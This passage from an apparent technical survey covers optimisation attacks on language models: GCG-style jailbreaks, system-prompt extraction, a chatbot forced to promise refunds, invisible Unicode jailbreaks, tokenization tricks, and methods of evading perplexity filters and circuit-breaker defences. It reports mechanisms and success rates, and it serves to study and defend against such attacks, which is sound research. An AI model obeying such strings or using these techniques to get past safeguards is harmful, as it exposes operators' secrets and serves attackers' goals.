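|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 25,420 | 100% | 100% | 69–73% | 91–100% |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 100% | 100% | 82% | – |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 10% |
| Chinese | 700 | – | – | 63% | – |
| Single characters | 94 | 73–100% | 31% | – | – |
| Invisible | 64 | No realistic attack found | | | |
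| Stacked accents | 48 | No realistic attack found | | | |

Each figure comes from one string or a few, so small differences mean little. Attacks with easy targets generally work under almost any restriction. Ending the reply requires the model to output only one token, and a 16-token attack string was enough to do it whatever text came before. Attacks targeting the 15-digit number still worked with punctuation and symbols alone, but success dropped to 31% with single characters.

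For the system-prompt attack, Geiping and colleagues gave the model instructions from a public collection and told it never to reveal them. They optimised each string on some of these prompts and tested it on others, so the string had to work as a general command to copy any system prompt. Their best string had a 90% success rate. Success was somewhat lower on other models, at 62% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat and 40% for the Vicuna model of the same size. When the reply also had to send the prompt to the attacker through an imaginary email function, the success rate was 55%.

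In this attack, non-alphabetic tokens did slightly better than the full ASCII set, which is about 16 times larger. But removing 1,399 tokens associated with programming from the ASCII set, such as brackets and certain keywords, made the attack less effective. Which tokens are allowed can therefore matter more than how many. Many successful strings looked like fragments of code, and Geiping and colleagues suggest that they lead the model to treat the input as a program to complete, where the rules of polite conversation do not apply. They also found strings that open a bracket and leave it for the model to close, as if the model were still writing the user's message. Neither trick is essential, since strings without code tokens still worked some of the time.

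The refund attack gave the opposite result. Geiping and colleagues set up a chatbot for a car dealer with instructions never to grant refunds, then had a customer ask for one on a $100,000 Honda Civic. With 64 ASCII tokens, they made the chatbot promise a full refund and ask for bank details in every reply. With non-alphabetic tokens, the score was 9.75%. This is probably because the system prompt is already in the model's input and only needs copying, whereas the attack string has to supply the refund promise. The successful refund strings are full of misspelled and scrambled pieces of the promised reply, which can't be written with punctuation.

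Length may compensate for this. In another test, a 256-token string of Chinese characters made the model answer a translation request with a web address. That address was probably in the model's training data, but Chinese text also made the model output an address new to it, with 100% success. To someone who can't read Chinese, the string looks like ordinary text worth pasting into a chatbot.

An attacker can sometimes get a long reply by forcing only its start. Geiping and colleagues used 64 tokens, all from a set of ordinary words, to make the model begin by repeating a greeting 24 times. It then drifted into gibberish and did not stop. Replies averaged 6,019 tokens, up from 128, which would increase the operator's spending and computing time. The target was short and repetitive, so this doesn't show that 64 tokens can make a model output thousands of tokens chosen by the attacker. A limit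 on reply length would stop the attack.

### Invisible text

GCG failed with the smallest token sets, which consisted of byte tokens. Tokenizers use byte tokens to spell out characters that have no token of their own, so one invisible character takes several tokens in a fixed order. Geiping and colleagues also had trouble with emoji, which a public prompt-hacking contest had set as its final challenge.

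Invisible text had failed earlier, but it worked in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used variation selectors. These are 256 Unicode characters that change how the preceding character looks, for example by turning a plain check mark into a coloured emoji. They have no visible effect after ordinary letters, so a harmful question followed by hundreds of them looks exactly like the question alone. The characters survive copying and pasting.

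Gao and colleagues used random search instead of gradients. At each step, the search changed ten neighbouring selectors at random and kept the change if it made a chosen opening word, such as "Sure", more likely. It tried several opening words and, after 10,000 steps, restarted the failed cases from strings that had worked on other questions. After five rounds, the attack succeeded on 100% of the 50 test questions for Vicuna and Mistral, 98% for Llama-2-Chat and 80% for Llama 3.1. GPT-4 judged the replies, and only those with the top score for harmfulness counted as successes. Random selectors succeeded on between 0% and 28% of the questions, so most of the effect came from the search.

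The easier target explains part of the difference from the earlier failure. A jailbreak needs a suitable opening word, and the attacker could sample several replies and keep the best. Nobody forced an exact number or command this way. The strings were also long, with 800 selectors for three of the models and 1,200 for Llama 3.1. Each selector usually takes three or four tokens, so the attack on Llama-2-Chat used about 3,200 of the 4,096 tokens the model can read. A tight length limit would block strings this long, and a service could remove the selectors from the input, since ordinary English text doesn't need them.

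### When the text is split again

GCG optimises a sequence of tokens, but most attackers can only send text. The service converts that text back into tokens, which may differ from the optimised ones.

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, explain why this happens. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. They split a text by applying the same merges in the same order, so each text has one standard split, but the vocabulary usually allows many others. For example, Llama 3 splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also tokens.

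Suppose an optimiser finds that the token "sun" followed by the token "flower" has the intended effect. The attacker sends the text "sunflower". If the vocabulary also has a token for the whole word, the model receives that one token instead of the two for which the optimiser calculated the loss.

Cherepanova and Zou found that removing or replacing a single token disabled more than 70% of working adversarial strings. Changing two or more tokens disabled over 90%, and deleting the punctuation disabled 97%. These strings had to make the model produce an exact sentence, so the figures may be lower for jailbreaks.

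The usual precaution is to decode every candidate into text, tokenise the text again, and discard the candidate if the tokens have changed. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for testing attacks, checked 750,000 candidates from 3,000 GCG runs and found that an existing GCG implementation discarded 54.7% of them.

That program still missed some candidates that were impossible to send as text, because it checked the suffix by itself. If a request ends in "rain" and the suffix starts with "bow", both can pass the check separately but merge into the token "rainbow" when joined. The same can happen between the suffix and the template text that follows the user's message. *AdversariaLLM* therefore splits the whole conversation into tokens at once. This raised the share of discarded candidates only to 56.4%, but it affected 94% of the runs, and in some of them up to 15% of the candidates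 that had passed the older check were impossible to send as text.

Correct handling, which includes a stricter filter, raised GCG's success on Llama-2-Chat by up to 28%. It also fixed misplaced spaces and the tokens that end a turn, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the merges. The result still means that some published success rates are too low because of programming errors, while others may count strings that no user could type.

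Geiping and colleagues mostly used ASCII tokens, partly because these are less likely to be split differently when the string is tokenised again. Someone attacking a chatbot through its message box can also test a string on a copy of the model with the same template. This is harder for an injection on a web page, because the attacker can't reproduce the surrounding text.

Geh and colleagues showed that an attacker who can choose how text is split into tokens can use this as a new kind of attack. They left the harmful request unchanged and searched only for a different way to split it. The models could still interpret the request, though less reliably as the split moved further from the standard one. On one set of harmful requests, the attack raised Llama 3's average score for how fully it answered from 0.02 to 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1. With GCG, the average was 0.07. Safety training uses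 standard splits, so it may carry over poorly to unusual ones. The attack requires sending token numbers directly, but hosted models generally accept only text, so it is mainly available to people who run the model themselves.

### Where the string sits

GCG normally puts the string at the end of the request, and for years most researchers left it there. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested every possible insertion point in 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-Chat. They inserted five tokens at one point at a time, ran 100 steps of GCG, and found that the end never gave the lowest final loss.

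This result is less decisive than it sounds. A request of 15 tokens has 16 insertion points, so if position made no difference, the end would be the best in only about three of 50 cases, and there would be about a 4% chance of it being the best in none. The result does show that the end has no special advantage.

One attack spreads the adversarial tokens over several points. It first inserts a placeholder token at every point and runs the model once to measure the attention from the positions just before the reply to each placeholder. It then puts more adversarial tokens at the points that receive more attention and optimises them with GCG as usual. The extra step takes about 200 milliseconds. Success was 14% higher on average across several models and variants of GCG.

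In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) compared placing an adversarial string before the request with placing it after, using 100 harmful requests and five open models. The string in front succeeded more often on Qwen (60% against 45%) and less often on Mistral (71% against 94%). On the other three models the difference was at most eight percentage points, which is too small to mean much with 100 requests. They also found that strings in front could succeed even though the model's later layers paid more attention to the request than to the string, so attention doesn't fully predict where a string will work.

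Moving an adversarial string after optimising it can matter more than choosing its position beforehand. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-Chat worked on Vicuna in 24% of cases when placed after the request. When Eddoubi and colleagues also tried them before the request and counted a success in either position, the rate was 73%. Some of that gain may come from having a second attempt.

These options mostly help jailbreakers. Someone who plants a string in an email or a web page can choose where it goes within that text, but can't insert tokens into the user's request or decide whether the request comes before or after the email or page.

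## Experiments on what counts as the required output

An attack can produce its target output and still give the attacker nothing useful. GCG lowers the token-forcing loss of whatever text the attacker picked, so the result depends on what the model does once it has written that text. Attackers make four kinds of demand, listed here from the loosest to the strictest:

1. **An agreeable opening.** The reply has to begin with words like "Sure, here is", and anything may follow.
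2. **A complete and useful answer.** The model has to carry out the request in full, in any wording.
3. **An exact string.** The chosen text has to appear in the reply, like the 15-digit number that Geiping and colleagues forced.
4. **An exact string with nothing else around it.** The reply has to consist of the chosen text alone, for instance because a program will read it as a command.

Most jailbreak attacks optimise for an agreeable opening in the hope of getting a complete answer.

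### How the agreeable opening fails

The standard loss cannot tell a useful answer from a refusal that starts politely. If $y_p$ is the opening and $y_c$ is whatever comes after it, the probability that GCG tries to raise is a sum over all possible continuations:

$$p(y_p\mid x)=\sum_{y_c}p(y_p\,y_c\mid x).$$

A reply that begins "Sure, here is" and then declines adds to this sum just as a harmful answer does.

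In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens by running GCG 800 times against Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, using 50 very harmful requests, and labelling every reply by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic, and roughly 90% of the attacks failed on each model. Some replies were refusals, some repeated the opening and stopped, and others began as asked and then did something else. In one reply, a model asked how to plant a bomb gave gardening advice, recommending regular watering.

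The older Llama 2 mostly refused outright. Gemma 2 rarely refused, but its answers were almost always incomplete or evasive. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers had begun training models to recover after they begin a response by agreeing.

A better optimiser would not have solved the problem. The strings with the lowest loss avoided direct refusals, but more than 80% of them still failed. Zhu and colleagues also wrote the required opening directly into the model's reply, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and most replies still failed. Lengthening the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 13% to 26%, but left it below 17% on the three newer models.

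*PrisonBreak* (2024) describes similar failures in an attack that alters a model's weights, not its input. Some replies backtracked into a refusal, and others got stuck on the agreeable words and became repetitive nonsense. Because this attack doesn't search for text, the target output must be at least partly responsible for the failures.

Penalising refusals instead of rewarding agreement can fail too. Geiping and colleagues optimised strings to make a set of stock refusal phrases as unlikely as possible. Llama-2-Chat still refused, but in mock-Shakespearean English, telling one user who wanted to spy through a neighbour's webcam that "thou art but a scurvy knave". The loss was low because the stock phrases were unlikely in that style.

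### Openings that suit the model

One remedy is to keep the required opening but choose wording the model is more likely to use. Llama 3 tends to begin with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues dropped "Sure" from the target, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

They then automated the choice of opening. Models without safety training wrote candidates for each request, and two tests ranked them. The first test put the opening into the target model's reply and checked how often a harmful answer followed. The second measured how probable the opening was before any optimisation. The tests often conflict, because a longer opening makes a harmful answer more likely to follow but is harder to get the model to produce.

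The table compares the usual opening with one chosen this way. In the first pair of columns, GCG added a 40-token suffix to the request. In the second, it wrote the entire 40-token message and left the request out.

| Model | Suffix, usual opening | Suffix, chosen opening | Whole message, usual opening | Whole message, chosen opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 26% | 39% | 42% | 73% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 70% | 14% | 80% |
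| Llama 3.1 | 17% | 54% | 47% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 10% | 51% | 7% | 51% |

The same automated judge helped choose the openings and scored the results, which could inflate the gains, but the gains were also large under three other judges. The attacks were still less dangerous than one might infer from the percentages. Zhu and colleagues noted that no reply contained materially harmful information that wasn't already on the public internet.

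Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that the standard loss imposes two constraints that a jailbreaker doesn't need. First, the model has to open with a particular phrase without being instructed to. Second, every token of that phrase counts towards the loss, including trivial formatting. For example, Llama 3 tends to put "Step 1" in bold, so a target with a plain "Step 1" penalises strings that already produce the harmful answer.

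To remove the first constraint, they wrote the desired opening into the message as guidance. To remove the second, they computed the loss only on the first few tokens of the target. They placed a universal 100-token string before each request, optimised it on 20 requests, and tested it on 200 requests from HarmBench. Their baseline was GCG with an opening already adapted to each model. The last two columns give the average success of the same strings on seven other models.

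| Constraint removed | Llama 3 | Llama 2 | Transfer from Llama 3 | Transfer from Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.5% | 50.8% | 18.4% | 20.5% |
| Later tokens only | 25.8% | 20.7% | 14.1% | 18.6% |
| Unrequested phrase only | 51.0% | 81.7% | 44.8% | 49.3% |
| Both | 85.2% | 77.8% | 50.3% | 49.9% |

Most of the gain comes from stating the wanted opening in the message. On Llama 3, ignoring the later tokens helped a lot when the message contained that guidance, but made the results worse without it. The improved attack is therefore partly an ordinary instruction, with an optimised string to make the model follow it.

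The full method's success rate also varied less between runs. Over three runs on Llama 3, its standard deviation was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 27.6 for the baseline. The baseline's 31.5% success rate is therefore a rough estimate, and so is the size of the improvement.

### Scoring the model's own answers

A more radical remedy is to stop prescribing the text. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, let a second model judge what the attacked model actually writes. The attack looks for the input $x$ that maximises the average score over the model's possible replies $y$:

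$$\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(y)].$$

$R(y)$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply $y$ is harmful. If the judge is accurate, the average of $R(y)$ is the probability of getting a harmful reply, which is what a jailbreaker cares about.

Nobody can average over all possible replies, so the attack works from a few samples. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that dates from 1992, estimates the gradient as

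$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl[R(y^{(i)})-b^{(i)}\bigr]\,\nabla\log p(y^{(i)}\mid x),$$

where $b^{(i)}$ is roughly the average score of the other samples. Replies that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. The standard attack is the special case in which the only sample is the agreeable opening and its score is always 1.

At the start of an attack, nearly every sampled reply is a refusal, which gives the search little to aim for. Geisler and colleagues therefore used up to four replies at each step:

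- the usual agreeable opening, which the model may extend;
- one random sample;
- the reply the model gives when it always picks the most probable token;
- the most likely harmful reply found so far, if there is one.

The judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply were also scored to detect partial progress. The rest of the setup followed GCG with its usual settings.

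In one run on Llama 3, a randomly sampled reply became harmful at step 7, and the most probable reply became harmful at step 17. After that, the probability of the agreeable opening fell again. The search had used that opening as a starting point, then moved to an answer the model was more likely to produce.

On 200 HarmBench requests, success rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2. On Vicuna, which was already easy to attack, it rose from 86% to 95%.

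The new objective also revealed weaknesses in a defence that had looked almost perfect. Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful text. Against a version of Llama 3 with this defence, ordinary GCG succeeded 2% of the time, GCG with the openings from *AdvPrefix* 14%, and the REINFORCE version 23%. Geisler and colleagues then replaced the agreeable opening with harmful answers they had already obtained from the undefended Llama 3. That raised success to 50%, but only among requests for which they had such an answer. Counting all the other requests as failures, the success rate would be about a third. Many of the defended model's replies also stuttered later on, so some of these successes may be of little use to an attacker.

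In ablation tests, adding a random sample to the agreeable opening left the success rate on Llama 3 at about 35%. Adding the best harmful reply so far raised it to 56%, and adding the most probable reply raised it to 73%.

The choice of objective had a larger effect than the quality of the gradient. When Geisler and colleagues picked replacement tokens at random but scored the candidates with the new objective, the attack clearly beat ordinary GCG. Gradients of the old loss also worked well with the new scoring.

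A search guided by a judge may exploit that judge's mistakes, and here the same judge also gave the final scores. A second experiment makes it less likely that this explains all of the improvement. Geisler and colleagues combined their objective with an attack that optimises a continuous version of the prompt, and used one judge during the search and another for the final scores. Success still rose from 54% to 84% on a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 57% to 69% on Llama 3, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2.

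Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, keep the agreeable opening as the target but add a penalty for unwanted output. At first, the penalty applies to refusals collected from the model beforehand. Once the reply starts roughly as intended, it applies to the model's latest unsatisfactory continuation, such as code that gives a function a dangerous name but does something harmless. On Llama 2, the method succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 54% for GCG. It also changes how GCG selects tokens, so the penalties may not account for all of the improvement. An earlier attack that used a more explicit opening also reached 100%, so this test can no longer separate the best attacks.

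### Exact strings and the text after them

When the required output is an exact string, nobody has to judge whether an answer is useful, and a short string can be easier to force than a complete harmful answer. In *Claudini*, even the best older method, after tuning, made the 70-billion-parameter model hardened against prompt injection write "Hacked" in 82% of cases. GCG had a success rate of about 10% in Zhu and colleagues' hand-labelled test, although the models there were smaller and lacked that hardening.

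Published tests that require an exact string, including those by Cherepanova and Zou and by Geiping and colleagues, usually allow other text around it in the reply. Their success rates may therefore be too high for an attacker who needs the string alone.

Models sometimes add text of their own to the required output. After Geiping and colleagues forced the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat to swear at the user, it added, "This is a safe and respectful space!" The smaller version swore and then apologised for being unable to comply. Other models responded to the swearing as if the user had written it, and one asked why the user was saying that. Geiping and colleagues attribute some of these cases to strings that blur the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply.

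Llama-2-Chat does not always recover. Another string made it name a television comedy character as president of the United States, and it then elaborated on the false claim.

Whether a recovery defeats the attack depends on the attacker's aim. An apology after a full set of harmful instructions changes little for a jailbreaker, but extra words around a command may stop a tool from accepting it. An attacker who wants the string $t$ alone can make it the start of the reply and add the end-of-reply token to the target, which gives the loss

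$$-\log p(t\mid x)-\log p(\text{end}\mid x,t).$$

Geiping and colleagues forced that token easily, but their test did not require a chosen message before it.

Forcing the opening of a response is enough for an attacker who only wants to make an assistant useless, since nothing needs to follow a refusal. Geiping and colleagues also optimised strings that made Llama-2-Chat refuse regardless of the text before them. Several of these strings contained words about bombs or guns.

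### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, so the attacker's opening no longer comes first. The probability of an answer $a$ is now a sum over every chain of reasoning $r$ that could precede it:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r).$$

The attacker needs an input that makes the answer likely after whatever reasoning the model generates, and each change to the adversarial string can change that reasoning.

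Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* when they tested small models they had trained to reason about whether a request was safe. The reasoning averaged between 290 and 457 tokens, depending on the type of request. Ordinary GCG computes the loss of a candidate string in one run of the model. To compute the loss on the final answer, it would first have to generate the reasoning, which takes hundreds of successive runs for each of the 512 candidates. Kim and colleagues considered this infeasible, so they used GCG to try to make the model start with a harmful answer instead of its reasoning.

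The attack produced three unusual kinds of reply. In the first, the model wrote a harmful answer where its reasoning should have been, closed the reasoning section, and then gave a safe answer. In the second, it began with the agreeable opening and then immediately refused. In the third, it kept reasoning without finishing and never considered the harmful content.

Kim and colleagues scored only the text after the reasoning, or the whole reply if the model never closed the reasoning section. By their figures, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time on the model trained by reinforcement learning and 18% on one trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Both were safer under GCG than a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer directly, which has no later opportunity to correct a harmful opening. Kim and colleagues expect a better target or more computing power to strengthen the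 attack, so these rates are not an upper limit.

Yang (2025), in *The Cost of Thinking*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off and found the opposite effect. Turning reasoning on raised GCG's success rate on the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 0.8% to 9.2% on one set of requests and from 13% to 26% on another. Yang suggests that the models recognise the harm and answer anyway, since about 80% of the harmful replies contained a phrase from a list of refusals. This is weak evidence, because the list includes common expressions such as "never" and "is not".

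The two results may differ partly because the studies count different things as output. One of the examples that Yang gave the judges includes the model's reasoning. Yang could therefore count a reply with harmful reasoning and a safe answer as a successful attack, while Kim and colleagues would count it as a failed one. Tests of other kinds of attack are also inconclusive. Across 35 tests in *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against reasoning models and 45.5% of the time against comparable models without reasoning, with reasoning models doing better in some categories and worse in others.

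*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) tested a fixed set of attack prompts designed to make models reveal exact entries from a protected database. On two recent Qwen models, about 22% of the successful attacks revealed the entry only in the reasoning, so an attacker who sees only the final answer would miss them. Another 68% revealed it only in the answer, and 10% revealed it in both.

Attackers can also include the model's reasoning in the target output. *Claudini* did this with a model that normally reasons before it classifies a message as safe or unsafe. The target was a complete output with no reasoning and a verdict of "safe". This was strict because it specified every token, but the output was very short. The best algorithm written by an AI agent succeeded on 80% of new requests, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm.

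Another approach is to let the model reason but corrupt its reasoning. *When LLMs Copy to Think* (2025) describes placing strings in material the model reads, intended to steer the model when it copies part of them into its reasoning. The full objective was too hard to optimise directly, so the attack replaces it with a series of simpler ones before applying GCG.

Larger models may be more vulnerable once hostile text gets into their reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that when jailbreak text was inserted directly into the reasoning, the smallest model in each family resisted it best. When the attack was in the user's message instead, the larger models in one family did better. Models that search the web or run code while reasoning could bring in such text through the results.

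An attacker who wants to waste an operator's computing time doesn't need to control the model's answer. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses GCG with a three-part loss designed to make the reasoning needlessly long.

Geisler and colleagues' objective could in principle handle reasoning too, because it scores complete replies and requires generating only a few per step, which all 512 candidates share. However, they tested it on models that answer directly, and they cut replies off at 128 tokens during the search. The reasoning in Kim and colleagues' model averages more than twice that length, so an attack on the final answer would need much longer samples.

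## Experiments on readable attack text and perplexity filters

GCG's strings look like gibberish, but this is a disadvantage only if a person or program inspects the input. Usually nobody checks what users type into a chatbot, as Jain and colleagues argued. Text planted in an email or shared document is more exposed, because the recipient may read it before an assistant does. The attacker can hide the text from people, as Greshake and colleagues did on a web page, but a filter that receives the same characters as the model will still process it.

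Human readers may fail to notice fluent attack text even when they can see it. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 16 annotators who knew about the possible attacks labelled 400 model responses as attacked or not. They flagged 14% of the responses influenced by an optimised preamble and 12% of the unattacked responses. This is only indirect evidence about attack prompts, because the annotators judged the model's responses, not the preamble.

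### What perplexity measures

The usual automatic check is a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds too improbable. For a text of $t$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right).$$

If every token has a probability of 1/50 given the tokens before it, the perplexity is 50. If every token has a probability of 1/5,000, it is 5,000. Now suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens of the second kind to 80 of the first. Because the formula averages logarithms, the result is much closer to 50 than to 5,000:

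$$\exp(0.8\log 50+0.2\log 5000)\approx 126.$$

A filter that blocks every prompt with a perplexity above 1,000 would let this one through. In this example, even with only 11 ordinary tokens alongside the 20 improbable ones, the prompt's perplexity would be below the threshold.

Many filters therefore score short windows of text as well as, or instead of, the whole prompt. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) moves a window of $w$ tokens along the prompt and uses the highest score:

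$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\max}(x)=\max_j\exp\left(-\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=j}^{j+w-1}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right).$$

A ten-token window that falls entirely inside the improbable part of the example scores 5,000, however much ordinary text surrounds it.

A drawback of short windows is that one odd word can dominate their perplexity. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 assigns a perplexity of about 137 to a four-word sentence calling a film good. Doubling the last letter of "good" raises the perplexity to 1,045, while replacing "good" with "bad", which reverses the meaning, raises it only to 237. Perplexity measures how surprising text is, so a harmless typo can score higher than a harmful request.

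### The filters of 2023

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran GCG against Vicuna for 50 hours on one data-centre GPU and collected 1,407 prompts. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of these prompts and of about 175,000 ordinary prompts from public datasets. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The only GCG prompts below 200 still had the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts from, and these did not work as attacks.

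Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially single words, short phrases, non-English text, mathematics, code and misspelled English, so a filter based on perplexity alone would flag them too. Many of the highest-scoring ordinary prompts were very short, whereas a GCG prompt contains a full request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. In a test, it caught 355 of 359 optimised GCG prompts, all of which they counted as attacks whether or not they had made a model comply. It missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people, which read like normal text.

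Jain and colleagues used the protected model to compute perplexity. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, so that no unmodified request would trigger the filter. On five models of about seven billion parameters, a filter that checked text in ten-token windows caught every GCG prompt.

The same filter blocked 8.9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 16% on one of the models. The whole-prompt version blocked 6.3%. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, an 8.9% false-alarm rate means almost 900 false alarms for each attack caught. People who write code or use a language that the scoring model handles poorly will trigger the filter more often. Jain and colleagues considered this many false alarms unacceptable for a filter that simply rejects prompts. They suggested sending suspicious prompts through further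 checks or using the scores to help identify malicious users.

### Building fluency into the search

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for text that is both effective and probable. The simplest way is to add a penalty for improbable text to the loss. GBDA, the attack by Guo and colleagues that optimises a table of token probabilities, had done this two years before the filters appeared. Its full loss is

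$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho,$$

where NLL is the negative log-probability that a language model gives to the text, $\rho$ measures how far its meaning has moved from the original, and the two weights set the balance. Because the table is continuous, gradient descent can lower all three terms together.

With the penalties included, GBDA cut the accuracy of three kinds of text classifier below 10% on almost every task and took about 20 seconds per example. Without the fluency penalty, it joined word fragments together. With the penalty, it mostly swapped whole words and kept the grammar, although it changed a news story about accession talks with Turkey into one about talks with Barcelona. In Zou and colleagues' tests, however, GBDA rarely got chat models to comply.

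Jain and colleagues added a similar penalty to GCG:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, the resulting prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The success rate also fell to roughly that of harmful requests without a suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Five tokens did worse than 10 on both measures. Since these are separate rates, the share of 10-token attacks that both succeeded and passed the windowed filter could be anything from zero to 32%.

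GCG is badly suited to writing fluent text because it changes one token in the middle of a string, and the new token has to fit the text on both sides. When an attack writes from left to right, each token only has to fit the text before it. One such attack is AutoDAN (unrelated to the AutoDAN that evolves readable prompts), which chooses each new token by combining the gradient of the jailbreak loss with the token's probability as a continuation of the text. It is slow, taking over an hour per prompt on Vicuna according to *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024).

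Their own attack, BEAST, drops the gradients and uses beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel. At each step, it does the following:

1. For each of the $k$ suffixes it is keeping, draw $k$ possible next tokens from the target model's own predictions.
2. Measure how probable each of the $k^2$ extended suffixes makes an agreeable reply.
3. Keep the best $k$ and repeat, up to a length of 40 tokens.

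The suffix stays fairly readable because the attack picks every token from the model's likely continuations. A larger $k$ gives the attacker more choice but admits less likely tokens. On Vicuna, $k=3$ gave a 66% success rate in ten seconds, and $k=15$ gave 98% in under three minutes.

Sadasivan and colleagues then added a whole-prompt perplexity filter and set its threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request. The table shows success rates on Vicuna-7B with one or two minutes of GPU time per prompt. In the PAIR attack, one language model writes prompts and revises them after seeing the target's replies.

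| Attack | One minute | One minute, with filter | Two minutes | Two minutes, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 89% | 70% | 96% | 70% |
| PAIR | 46% | 40% | 56% | 46% |
| AutoDAN (left to right) | 20% | 14% | 32% | 20% |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 10% | 6% | 24% | 18% |

Running BEAST for a second minute raised its success rate only when there was no perplexity filter. The extra successes probably came from less readable suffixes, which the filter blocked.

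Sadasivan and colleagues used a lenient test of success. They sampled five replies and counted an attack as successful if any contained no stock refusal phrase. However, when they showed 50 attack prompts and Vicuna's replies to people, the raters judged that 96% of the replies gave the harmful information requested, so the phrase test was fairly accurate here. Vicuna was also an easy target. With no filter applied, BEAST succeeded against Llama-2-Chat only 9% of the time after one minute and 12% after two.

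A fourth approach is to train a language model to write the suffixes. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, searched for suffixes that made a target model comply while a second model still found them probable. They trained the generator on the results, used the improved generator to search for better suffixes, and repeated the cycle. The loss again combines two terms:

$$-\sum_t\frac{1}{t}\log p_{\text{target}}(y_t\mid x,q,y_{<t})\;-\;\lambda\sum_t\log p_{\text{base}}(q_t\mid x,q_{<t}).$$

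Here $x$ is the request, $q$ the suffix and $y$ the desired reply. The factor $1/t$ gives the most weight to the first words of the reply. The attacker needs the target's probabilities during training but not its gradients.

The trained generator writes a suffix in one or two seconds, while GCG and the left-to-right AutoDAN took between 20 minutes and several hours. Unlike a universal string, each suffix is tailored to its request, often by adding an innocent-sounding setting such as a lecture. Paulus and colleagues report higher success and lower perplexity than either older method. The time per suffix excludes training, so the generator saves time overall for an attacker who has many requests or wants many attempts at the same one.

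Diffusion language models offer another way to produce fluent text. They can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a passage, so an attacker can supply the desired reply and have the model fill in a prompt that might have led to it. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) found that prompts written this way had about the same perplexity as ordinary chat messages. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) combines this idea with GCG. It keeps an exact target output but uses a diffusion model instead of the gradient to propose replacement tokens. According to the paper, other readable attacks rewrite the request so heavily that the answer may no longer serve the attacker's purpose.

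### The N-gram threat model

Attacks are hard to compare when they differ in fluency and in the compute they use. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) sets common limits for all attacks. The chat provider chooses a system prompt and a fluency filter, and the attacker has a fixed computing budget.

The filter does not use a neural language model, because perplexities from different models aren't comparable and are hard to interpret. It uses counts of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text. The probability of a token depends only on the one before it:

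$$p(x_i\mid x_{i-1})\approx\frac{\text{count}(x_{i-1}x_i)}{\text{count}(x_{i-1})},$$

with a small adjustment so that a pair missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. This is a bigram model, the simplest N-gram model that takes any context into account. The filter calculates perplexity over windows of eight tokens and blocks a prompt if any window scores above 38,276. Anyone can then look up which pairs caused a rejection.

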